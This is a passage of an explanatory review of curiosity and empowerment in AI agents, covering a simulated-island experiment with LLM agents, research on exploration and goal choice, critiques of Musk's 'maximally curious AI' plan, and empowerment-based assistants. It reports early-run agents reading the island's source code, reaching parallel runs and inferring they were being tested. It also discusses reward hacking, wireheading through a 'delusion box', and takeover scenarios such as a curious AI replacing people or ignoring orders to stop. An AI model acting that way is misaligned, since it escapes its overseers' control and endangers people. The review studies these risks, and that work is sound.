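| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
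| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the files. To check this, the researchers erased particular notes. When agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, its average fell from six five-block towers to two, which is the most that twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other tasks did not change.

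Some notes hurt the agents' performance. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased this note. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never stepped onto a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the later tasks.

The comparison shows that 30 hours of experience helped the agents. No group spent 30 hours on assigned exercises, so it is unclear whether play taught the agents more than exercises would have.

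### A throw that nobody planned

The top of the Spire is 20 units high, and a block thrown straight up at full speed by a standing agent reached 19.55. Six agents found that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this.

In its sixth hour, agent 1 expected a block thrown mid-jump to reach about 26 units, but it reached 32.24. The agent proposed that the block had gained the agent's upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should peak lower than a standing throw, even though the agent would release the block from higher up. The agent tried a falling throw, and the block reached only 16.27.

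The island's code shows that the agent was right. A block's launch velocity is

v = s·d + 6u + 0.35·v_body

where s is the chosen speed, up to 10, d is the direction of the throw, u is a unit vector pointing up and v_body is the velocity of the agent's body. A standing agent that throws straight up at full speed launches the block at 16. If its body is rising at 8, the block leaves at 18.8, and if it is falling at 8, at 13.2. Height gained grows with the square of launch speed, so the first block rises 38 per cent further above its release point than a standing throw, and the second 32 per cent less.

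The coding assistant Codex added the last term in the formula while writing the island's code, though nobody on the team had asked for it. Anyone who had read the code carefully could have foreseen the trick, so it was surprising partly because the designers didn't fully know their own island. But designers will rarely know a more complicated world any better. If something fragile had stood on the Spire, they might have assumed that no agent on the ground could hit it.

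In early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents, some also read the source code that defined the island or came across parallel runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started taking notes on what it was testing.

### How far the instructions encouraged play

Each agent received a prompt describing it as "a being living in your world" and a persona file describing it as naturally curious, easily bored and in love with exploring. An agent that simply followed these instructions would have explored.

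The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the persona file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, these agents still had the memory templates, which included prompts for techniques and hypotheses, and still received the message to continue. Although the agents chose their own activities, the control program did much to keep them active. The message to continue mattered because the model often ended its turn as though it had finished, and the hourly resets helped to prevent it from idling in long sessions.

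The model seems to have mattered more than the persona. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 received the full persona but did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground. Training probably explains much of the difference, although each model also ran in a different coding assistant.

Nobody computed an intrinsic reward for these agents. Eko's curiosity consisted of a description in a prompt and whatever habits the model had acquired in training, whereas the robot dog's was a formula that raised or lowered a number after each action. Some agents wrote as if the island mattered to them. Near the end of one session, agent 1 walked among scattered blocks that were about to disappear, saying it wanted to "feel it now". This is weak evidence that the agent itself cared about the island, since its persona file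 described it as "becoming someone".

### Five conditions for curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language-model agents explore by sampling, not out of curiosity. Its co-authors include Schmidhuber, who built the first curious controllers. A trained model is a fixed function that maps its input text to probabilities for the next token. Exploring changes the input text but leaves the function the same. The paper holds that curiosity also requires a model of the environment that improves as the agent acts.

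They set out five conditions for curiosity. An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone gave it, and one that meets all five is curious in an open-ended way. They also suggest tests of the first four for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The last column of the table applies the conditions to the island.

| Condition | Proposed test | Evidence from the island |
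|---|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond | Score predictions that the agent makes before acting | Agent 1 predicted the heights of throws, but nobody scored predictions systematically |
| Improve the predictions through current interaction | See whether errors fall more than for an agent without the same observations | Experience raised task scores, but nobody measured prediction errors |
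| Choose actions for what they are likely to teach | See whether the agent prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops when its curiosity signal is removed | Agent 1 chose a revealing test, but there was no signal to remove |
| Keep the improvement beyond the context window | Clear the agent's context, with and without its stored notes | Skills survived the resets, and some disappeared with the notes |
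| Choose what to investigate | None | The agents chose their own activities, on an island that people had designed |

The fourth condition has the best support, though Amayuelas and colleagues would still object that keeping notes is not enough. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft* and stores useful code for later, never picks an action because it expects the result to improve its predictions. The same objection seems to apply to Agent 12's drawings, but not to Agent 1's falling throw, which the agent chose to find out whether its explanation was right. But this is one experiment, which Cloos and colleagues picked as an especially good example, so it does not show that expected learning generally guided the agents' choices.

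WorldLLM meets the first four conditions, but the surprise bonus that Dai and colleagues used fails the first because it depends only on the model's own text. When the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues say only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". That conclusion fits the island agents better than the paper's broader claim that current agents merely sample.

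### Learning without changing the function

A fixed function can still learn from its inputs. Suppose a program predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. It predicts 0.5 before the first toss and 0.83 after nine heads in ten, so it gets better at predicting a biased coin. Defenders of in-context learning say that language models do something similar on a much larger scale as their context fills with observations.

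Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy their first two conditions. They reply that in-context learning alone does not make an agent act in order to learn, and that its gains vanish when the observations drop out of the context. On the island, the memory files largely solved the second problem. The remaining disagreement is about why the agents acted as they did, which cannot be settled by the plausible reasons they gave in a transcript. Removing the persona file is not equivalent to removing a curiosity signal, because the disposition to explore may come from training.

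### Discoveries that agents ignore

Agents with a task often ignore useful things they were not looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where three agents would come across them. In command-line tasks, the agents saw the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In everyday tasks involving simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that returned the full solution in 97.5 per cent of attempts, and used the command in 0.5 per cent.

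The agents typically never mentioned the solution in their reasoning. Engländer and colleagues had another model examine this reasoning, and it found no case of an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion. This suggests that the agents were not avoiding a trap or refusing to cheat. They used the same information far more often when the researchers put it directly in the prompt.

Agents used the solution more often when they reasoned more. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11 per cent of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest. A dedicated file-editing tool made agents better at their tasks but less likely to investigate what they had found. Three attempts to train agents to notice more failed.

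In a counterexample from the island, an inexperienced agent with the tower-building task reported that it had built two towers, the maximum possible, but kept looking around. It noticed an unfamiliar block near the rock, worked out where the block had come from and finished with five towers. That agent ran on a different model and had the curious persona, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

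Free exploration also varies between models. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents without a task had up to 100 steps to explore each of three environments. The open-source models explored little. Claude Opus 4.5 found an average of 89.5 per cent of the places, objects and states on the researchers' checklist, and exploring first raised its later success rate by 8.6 percentage points. Poor exploration sometimes made later performance worse. Agent 12's mistaken note about jumping probably had the same effect.

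### Choosing the easy potion

Most models settle for less than people do when they can choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six.

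People tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them. They brewed the potion they had chosen 40 per cent of the time during free play and got 64 per cent right in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during free play, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they had kept brewing potions they could already make. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes, but its runs varied much less than people's games did. Asking models to act like the human participants made little difference.

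Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition a sign of reward hacking. That label is debatable, because the players were free to pick any potion and nobody had told them to learn all six. The repetition does show how much a designer may assume about what an agent will do when it can choose freely. The island agents were more varied, but they used a newer model, had far more time and could invent goals instead of choosing from a list.

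### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* why such freedom is hard to control. They distinguish what designers hope for, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward usually measures what designers hope for directly, such as accuracy for a program that labels pictures. In an open-ended system, the reward is often based on a guess about which conditions will lead to something worthwhile.

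Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their main example. It favors survival and reproduction, yet it produced people, who use birth control and care about justice. The researchers think much of what is valuable in human life depends on this departure from what evolution favors. A designer who wants similar creativity may therefore want agents to develop goals beyond the ones they are rewarded for, which many safety researchers try to prevent.

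The researchers hoped the agents on the island would behave in varied ways but rewarded nothing, so the agents' inclinations came from training that other people had done for other purposes. A designer who dislikes the effects of a novelty bonus can lower its weight, but the researchers had no such weight to adjust. They could more easily control what the agents learned, because it was all stored in text files that they could read and edit. Deleting the files would return an agent to its starting point.

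*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that works at first may stop working as a system changes, so people must keep updating it. Eko's persona file stayed the same for 30 hours while its notes grew. By the end, a note like agent 12's could affect behavior more than the original instructions to explore.

### Tying curiosity to a purpose

In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose letting a robot choose its own goals, but only to serve something people want. They worry that curious robots get "hooked" on whatever they find interesting, and might search someone's bag or break fragile objects to see what happens.

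Their framework has three levels. A purpose is what people want, such as fruit sorted into containers. A desire is the robot's internal version of that purpose, which applies in any setting. A goal is a particular state that satisfies the desire, such as bananas in a basket in one kitchen or apples in a pot in another. The robot discovers the goals itself but concentrates on those that serve its desires. Designers can build in a desire, such as keeping the battery charged, or the robot can learn one from its user.

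Baldassarre and colleagues measure the value of a robot's free exploration by how well the robot later performs, on average, at the tasks people might give it. If a robot divides its practice equally among ten skills and its users need only two, four-fifths of the practice is wasted. A purpose would redirect that practice to the two skills they need. It might also have helped agent 12, which spent most of its time drawing and never learned to climb.

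But giving an agent a purpose can also prevent useful discoveries. Almost all the agents that explored freely learned to make cubes with the rock, and this proved key to building more towers. An agent told to practice stacking might never have thrown the rock. Baldassarre and colleagues also acknowledge that, under the framework, the robot's desire may not match the purpose, and the robot still has to decide between curiosity and its other desires when they conflict.

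### Whether an agent would stop playing

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, warn that an agent with truly intrinsic motivation, choosing tasks because it found them enjoyable, might prefer useless ones, or ones so far from its instructions that it escaped human control. They think today's agents lack such motivation because these agents act only on external inputs. Eko partly fits that description, since it needed a message to start and others to keep going.

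The warning is based on the definition of intrinsic motivation, not on an experiment. It also applies only if the agent's interest in its own activities outweighs its tendency to follow instructions. After 30 hours of play, the island agents still took up the tasks they were given and generally did them better than inexperienced agents. However, each task came at the start of a new session, when the agent had no game in progress. Cloos and colleagues did not test whether an agent would stop an activity when interrupted. They acknowledge that self-directed play could weaken obedience to instructions, and recommend confining it to closely monitored environments built for the purpose.

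## The proposal that a maximally curious AI would be safe

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make the most powerful AI systems safe, whereas Cloos and colleagues would keep self-directed agents confined. In July 2023 Musk said that his new company, xAI, would build a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe, and that this AI would be on humanity's side because people are interesting. Critics doubt that such an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could replace them with, or treat them well if it did. Mathematical work on idealised agents supports part of Musk's argument but gives little reason to expect that people would be safe.

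### Why curiosity is supposed to protect people

*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Alexander, 2023) quotes Musk's original statement at length. Musk said that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars", so an AI trying to understand the universe would want people around. He preferred curiosity to a built-in moral code because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program, and because an AI that has learned a moral code might easily flip to its opposite. People call this flip the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's opposite in the Super Mario games.

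Musk still makes the argument. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission to understand the universe was "profoundly important". xAI is now part of SpaceX.

1. People will not be able to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so their future depends on its values.
2. An AI that values understanding the universe will be curious about everything in it, including what becomes of humanity.
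3. It can find out what becomes of humanity only if humanity continues.
4. It would gain very little by getting rid of people.
5. It would therefore preserve humanity and want to see it grow.

The fourth step makes the argument stronger than it first appears. When Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find robots more interesting, Musk replied that eliminating humanity would allow only a minuscule increase in the number of identical robots, while losing all the information associated with humanity. If people take up a millionth of the resources within the AI's reach, they only have to teach it more than it would learn from a millionth more of what it already has, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the universe. Their loss would also be permanent, so an AI that was unsure what people could still teach it would have a reason to leave them alone.

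Musk does not present this as a guarantee. He told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, and that trying to give an AI this goal was better than not trying.

### Better uses for the Earth

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI that valued variety could build robots that differed from one another. Musk tends to compare people with rocks, but an AI that maximised its knowledge would compare them with the best alternative use of the same planet. If it learned 10 units a year from people and could learn 12 from something else in their place, it would replace them. Having other planets available would help people only if the AI could put the alternative on one of them and would learn little from a second copy on Earth.

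A curious AI's interest in people can also fade. Alexander expects that an AI that had studied human flourishing for long enough would know a great deal about it and move on. Suppose the AI learns 1,000 units in its first year of watching people, this amount halves every decade, and it could learn a steady 10 units a year by using the Earth for something else. After 70 years it would learn fewer than 8 units a year from people, so it would have a reason to get rid of them. The Playground robot's interest in biting faded in the same way once its predictions stopped improving.

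Musk could reply that humanity keeps changing, so the AI would always have something new to learn. That may be true for a long time, but the AI would also be getting better at predicting people, and their safety would depend on continuing to change in ways it couldn't yet predict.

The AI also might not be interested in what people value about themselves. In one of Alexander's examples, fingerprint formation turns out to be the most complex thing about people, while their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. An AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

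### From interest to good treatment

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to testing how long rats would struggle before drowning. A curious AI might likewise let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

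A maximally curious superintelligence might not need living people. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations, most of them crude, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. It would eventually lose interest in the simulations too and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

A defender of Musk's argument could answer that a simulation contains only what its builder knew to put in, so an AI that was unsure of its model would want real people to check it against. This is reasonable, but it only justifies keeping a sample of people under observation, which is far less than the thriving civilisation Musk hopes for.

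Musk has answered a version of this objection, though in reply to Patel, not Alexander. Patel remarked that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk said that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had created protected zones for them instead. This example supports his argument less than he suggests, because chimpanzees are endangered despite the protected zones, and curiosity also led scientists to experiment on captive chimpanzees for decades. People campaigned to end those experiments mainly out of concern for the animals.

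Patel also questioned whether seeking the truth makes an agent good. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had to be right about physics, and some of them willingly served those governments. Musk replied that scientists who cannot escape a system will do their physics within it. This may excuse some of the scientists, but Musk in effect conceded that someone can be good at physics and still serve terrible ends.

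Musk adds other values to curiosity. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, that human civilisation was its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would want to support humanity and see how it developed. In the same interview, published in Chinese as TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that a vastly superior AI would probably not care about people and might leave them alone, as people do with chimpanzees in the jungle.

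By December Musk was recommending that people give AI values such as freedom of thought and speech. In a Chinese version of that interview, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he praises an idea he had heard years earlier at a safety conference, that an AI should maximise humanity's collective freedom of action. That goal would protect people much more directly than curiosity does. It also brings back his 2023 question of who decides which values to program.

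### Several goals that all look like curiosity

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Developers reward some actions and penalise others, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose an AI is rewarded for exploring, then discovers Mayan cities and analyses the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. Once it was powerful enough, the easiest way to do that would be to empty the solar system. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate matters.

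Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Musk's second step, arguing that an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could find out most easily if humanity went nowhere.

These examples depend on whether the AI values learning or certainty. An AI rewarded for each thing it learns needs a world where there is still more to learn, while one rewarded for being certain does better in a world with less in it. The two goals can look alike early on, because studying something usually makes a learner more certain about it. They favor different actions once the AI can simplify the world instead of studying it. Simplifying the world would make the AI more certain without teaching it more, much as the language models rewarded for self-certainty became more confident without reasoning better.

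Alexander admits that every developer has trouble instilling goals, but thinks that aiming for curiosity would make the problem worse. Developers can test an AI that follows orders by giving it office work, where a curious AI would be less obviously useful. They may also want an AI slightly smarter than themselves to help with safety research, and a curious one might prefer to study insects. Small errors in defining curiosity could be unusually harmful, because they might produce an AI that wants to dissect people. Most importantly, the choice is hard to undo, because an AI that values only curiosity has no reason to stop when ordered to, whereas an obedient AI can be told to be curious and later told to stop.

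He is also unconvinced by the Waluigi effect, the idea that training an AI to have one trait tends to produce the opposite. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and in his experience it opposed Nazism. If the effect were real, he adds, training for curiosity could produce an AI that preferred moon dust to cities.

Musk proposes to solve the training problem by testing AI against reality. A rocket engine designed on false assumptions will blow up, so an AI that designs engines has to get the physics right. Patel objected that the AI could be right about the physics and still lie to people about what it had built. Musk replied that people fool one another all the time. When Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk said it was working on "debuggers" that would trace a mistake or a deception to its origin inside the network. If these debuggers worked, they would help whatever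 goal the AI was given, so they are not a reason to choose curiosity.

Musk answers the point about obedience with the first step of his argument, that nobody will be able to give orders to an AI so much more intelligent than people. *The Information* reported in August that he had told employees this loss of control was inevitable and that SpaceX therefore had to build such AI before its competitors. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who builds something that nobody can control. It would matter if the first builder could choose the AI's values and make them last, but that would require solving the problem Alexander describes.

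### An ideal seeker of knowledge

Some researchers have studied idealized agents whose only goal is knowledge. Laurent Orseau defined one in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). The agent starts with a list of every computer program that could be producing its observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. When a program makes a wrong prediction, the agent removes it from the list. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to remove the most total weight.

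Suppose eight programs remain, all equally likely. If four predict that an experiment will succeed and four predict that it will fail, running it gives the agent 1 bit of information. If one predicts a different result from the other seven, the experiment gives 0.54 bits on average. If all eight predict the same result, it gives no information.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what various ideal agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors, which the agent could program to show it anything. An agent that maximises reward would make the box show the highest possible reward at every step, and would then only need to keep itself running. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would make the box show something perfectly predictable.

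The knowledge-seeking agent would not choose to rely on the box. If it programmed the box to show a particular picture, all eight programs in the example would predict that picture, so seeing it would give the agent no information. If the box altered real observations, the altered versions could not reveal more about the world than the originals. Ring and Orseau concluded that, of the four kinds of agent they compared, only this one would behave as its designers intended.

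This supports Musk's belief that an AI devoted to understanding would stay in touch with reality, but such an AI could also do that by dissecting people. The conclusion also depends on the strong assumptions that the agent has unlimited computing power, that the world deterministically follows one of the programs on its list, and that the agent measures its knowledge perfectly. A real program can only estimate what it has learned, and its estimate can stay too high, as it did for Mantiuk and colleagues' agent on the ice.

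Orseau's first agent assumes a world without chance, so it would treat every coin toss as informative. In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter described a version for worlds with chance. It maximises the information it expects to gain about which program is correct, and they showed that it ignores pure noise and avoids traps it could never escape. Such an agent would have a reason not to destroy something it had not yet studied, which resembles the strongest part of Musk's argument.

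But the agent can run out of information to gain. If eight programs are equally likely, learning which one governs its world yields 3 bits in total. After that, no action can give it more information, so it would have no preference between a world with people and a world without them.

Musk wants an AI that keeps watching to see what humanity becomes. The 2013 agent would learn no more from a history that unfolds by chance under known rules than from a long series of coin tosses. An agent rewarded for every surprising event would keep watching, but a noisy television could hold its attention just as well. Designers would need a measure of interest between these two. Schmidhuber's compression progress is one attempt, but it also declines when the agent stops finding new regularities. In practice, an AI with limited computing power might never fully work out the rules that govern people, so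 its interest could last far longer than the example with eight programs suggests.

### Exploring until the agent breaks

An agent can also explore too much. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied reward-maximising agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. They proved that, under one assumption about the real environment, such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

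Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 at every step and has never pressed a certain button. In one possible world, the button destroys the agent. In another, which looks the same until someone presses the button, it leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever. An agent that thought the second world a million times less likely than the first would sensibly leave the button alone. But in the second world that agent would not be optimal, because it would earn 0.5 forever when it could have earned 1. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in both worlds has to press the button eventually, unless it loses the ability to do so.

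The same reasoning applies to any event the agent could cause. For every event it hasn't tried, there is some computable world in which that event leads to paradise. The argument assumes that in the real environment the agent's prospects never come arbitrarily close to the best possible, since an agent that already had almost everything would have no need to search for paradise.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, as a game-playing agent does when it starts again after dying. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption has misled researchers about how to explore safely when some mistakes are permanent. They propose an agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They guarantee only that the agent will eventually do about as well as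 the mentor.

The theorem covers reward-maximising agents that are guaranteed to explore extremely thoroughly, so it does not prove that Musk's AI would destroy itself. The 2013 knowledge-seeker, by contrast, avoids traps because a trapped agent learns nothing more. The theorem does show that it is dangerous to take "maximally curious" to mean leaving nothing untried, because an agent that tries everything it can would also try actions whose effects on people cannot be undone.

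### Curiosity as a stage of training

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might work, doubts that curiosity alone would direct an AI's attention to people. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series he revised in January 2026, he suggests that a purely curious AI might spend eternity running Rule 110 internally. This simple rule for updating a row of on-or-off cells produces endlessly complex patterns. Orseau's ideal agent would learn nothing from them because it has enough computing power to work them all out, but a real AI could keep finding new regularities in them while ignoring the physical world.

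Human babies appear to have an inborn mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes expects an AI to need something similar, at least early in training. If he is right, designers would have to build in the interest in people that Musk expects to follow from curiosity about the universe.

Byrnes also thinks that general intelligence probably requires a curiosity drive, but not the social instincts behind sympathy and guilt. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of these instincts. On his view, an AI would be curious by default, but would be kind only if developers worked out how to build kindness in and chose to do so.

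He expects the curiosity drive to be necessary early in training, when the AI knows nothing and has no other reason to look around. Developers could probably switch it off later. By then, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that looking for new information helps it invent things. Dai and colleagues' bonus for surprising text, which helped only when they phased it out, is a small example of a temporary drive.

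Others consider curiosity and the pursuit of empowerment almost unavoidable in any powerful AI. The real world seldom provides rewards as a video game does, so they think a capable learner has to generate its own motivation. Knowledge and control are also useful for almost any long-term goal. Byrnes agrees with this last point, but thinks that developers can add other drives they choose, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance. Both sides regard a drive for curiosity or empowerment as unsafe on its own.

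Agents also seek information because it helps with a task somebody has set them, so removing a curiosity reward does not remove the behaviour.

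## Assistants rewarded for the empowerment of humans

Research on empowerment has a mathematical counterpart to the goal Musk praised, maximising humanity's collective freedom of action. Designers keep the usual empowerment formula but calculate it from a person's possible actions and later observations rather than the machine's. The machine then chooses the action that leaves the person with the most influence over what happens next.

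Suppose someone is locked in one room of a house, and the door leads to three other rooms. Whatever they do, they will be in the same room a moment later, so their empowerment is zero. If a robot unlocks the door, they can be in any of four rooms, and their empowerment rises to 2 bits. A robot rewarded for the person's empowerment has a reason to unlock the door even if it doesn't know which room they want. Designers might therefore not have to tell a machine what people want, provided that people mostly want options.

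### A companion for a game player

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used the idea to control a character that helps the player of a computer game. In their test game, the player, the companion and the enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

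0.5 E_P + 0.2 E_C + 0.3 E_T

E_P is the player's empowerment, E_C is the companion's, and E_T is transfer empowerment, which measures how much the companion's actions could affect what the player observes.

The companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, because a dead player has no empowerment. If it had maximized only its own empowerment, it would have stayed out of narrow corridors, where it had few ways to move, but the transfer term made it follow the player through them. When enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first if the player could survive a hit, and otherwise sacrificed itself.

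The formula needed two corrections. The companion looked only two turns ahead, so it ignored injuries that would not kill the player within that time. To make every wound lower empowerment, the researchers changed the calculation so that a character's actions fail more often as its health declines. The companion also treated the player as being as likely to shoot it as to do anything else, so it tended to stay out of the player's line of fire. The researchers made it ignore player actions that would probably kill it.

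They found the weights by trial and error. An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. A player is about to go through a doorway, and the companion can stand in one of three places. The last three columns give each place's score under different weights, listed in the order player, companion, transfer.

| Companion's position | E_P | E_C | E_T | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
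|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the doorway | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | **1.8** | 1.7 |
| Beside the player | 3 | 2 | 1 | **2.2** | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| In the middle of another room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | **2.7** |

With the original weights, the companion stands beside the player. Giving more weight to the transfer term makes it block the doorway, because its next move from there determines whether the player can get through. Giving more weight to its own empowerment makes it wander off. The companion maximises its objective in all three cases, but it is useful only with the original weights.

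### Replacing the Three Laws of Robotics

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that a robot has no reliable way to interpret a word like "harm", whose meaning even courts dispute. They propose replacing each law with its own quantity.

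- Human empowerment corresponds roughly to the First Law. A robot that maximises it avoids injuring or obstructing people and protects them from other dangers.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment corresponds to the Second. It measures how much a person's actions could affect what the robot senses, the reverse of the transfer term in the game. The robot can raise it by staying within reach and reacting predictably.
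- The robot's own empowerment corresponds to the Third.

In one simulation, a laser that was harmless to the robot blocked a person's path. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let the person pass, but only if the person was close enough to use the gap. It was low when the robot stood right next to the person, because the robot got in the way.

Salge and Polani do not consider these quantities a complete ethics for robots. The match with the Second Law is especially loose, because mutual information measures whether the robot's response depends on the command, not whether it is the response the person wanted. A robot that always turned left when told to turn right, and vice versa, would have the same transfer empowerment as an obedient one.

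### Helping without guessing the goal

Many assistive programs try to infer a person's goal from their behaviour, which can go wrong if the program's model of people is inaccurate. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead added a measure of human empowerment to an agent's ordinary reward. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow, so they used a substitute based on simulating random actions. As far as they knew, nobody had successfully used empowerment to assist real people before.

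In one test, a software copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. With a moderate weight on empowerment, the copilot made the craft easier to control and improved their landings. When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. The method could not outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal.

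Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained neural networks to estimate the person's influence from experience. The assistant's reward is

r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)]ᵀ ψ(g)

Here s is the current situation, a_R is the assistant's action, a_H is the person's action and g is a later state. The networks φ, φ′ and ψ turn these into lists of numbers. Training adjusts the lists so that the product is large when g is likely to follow. The reward is therefore higher when knowing the person's action makes the later state easier to predict.

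Suppose a person ends up in a room to which the assistant assigned a probability of one-quarter before it knew their action, and 1 afterwards. In the ideal case, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a locked door would have kept the person in that room whatever they did, the reward is zero. This is the effective empowerment that Song and colleagues later estimated for language-model agents.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

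Programmers who use AI coding assistants often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant misjudged what they wanted. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to write only what a programmer would predictably write next. Their method, Empower, needs no ratings from users.

1. It takes an existing program and cuts it off at a random point.
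2. A language model calculates the probability of the next token of the real program, then of the next two tokens together, and so on.
3. The method selects the longest continuation whose total probability is above 2^(−η), where η is a number the researchers choose.
4. The assistant learns to write that continuation and stop.

If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, their running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With η at 0.32, the cut-off is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

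The connection with empowerment is an upper limit:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. High entropy does not guarantee influence, because the wording of a comment may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the rest of the program. The assistant receives no empowerment reward and instead learns by imitating text that the researchers selected with entropy's limit on influence in mind.

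Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 programming problems, with a language model in place of a human programmer. With an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate was more than twice as high as with the best alternative. They then asked 18 people to spend 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model, at most 20 tokens |
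|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 44 | 82 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People may simply have liked getting fewer and shorter suggestions. Assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens would have helped to test this explanation, but only the simulation included them, not the human study. The version that people used also had η set to 4, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.06. It would have written the fourth token too in the example above, so its success does not show that people want an assistant to stop at every decision.

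Saving people work does not always make them more capable. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for language models, includes one in which a student asks for guidance but not the answer. A model scores well if it gives useful help and lets the student work out the rest. The paper relates this to empowerment because learning increases a person's ability to shape the future. Beginners need to practise writing predictable code, so an assistant that writes it for them could increase their options now but reduce them later.

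### When helping one person harms another

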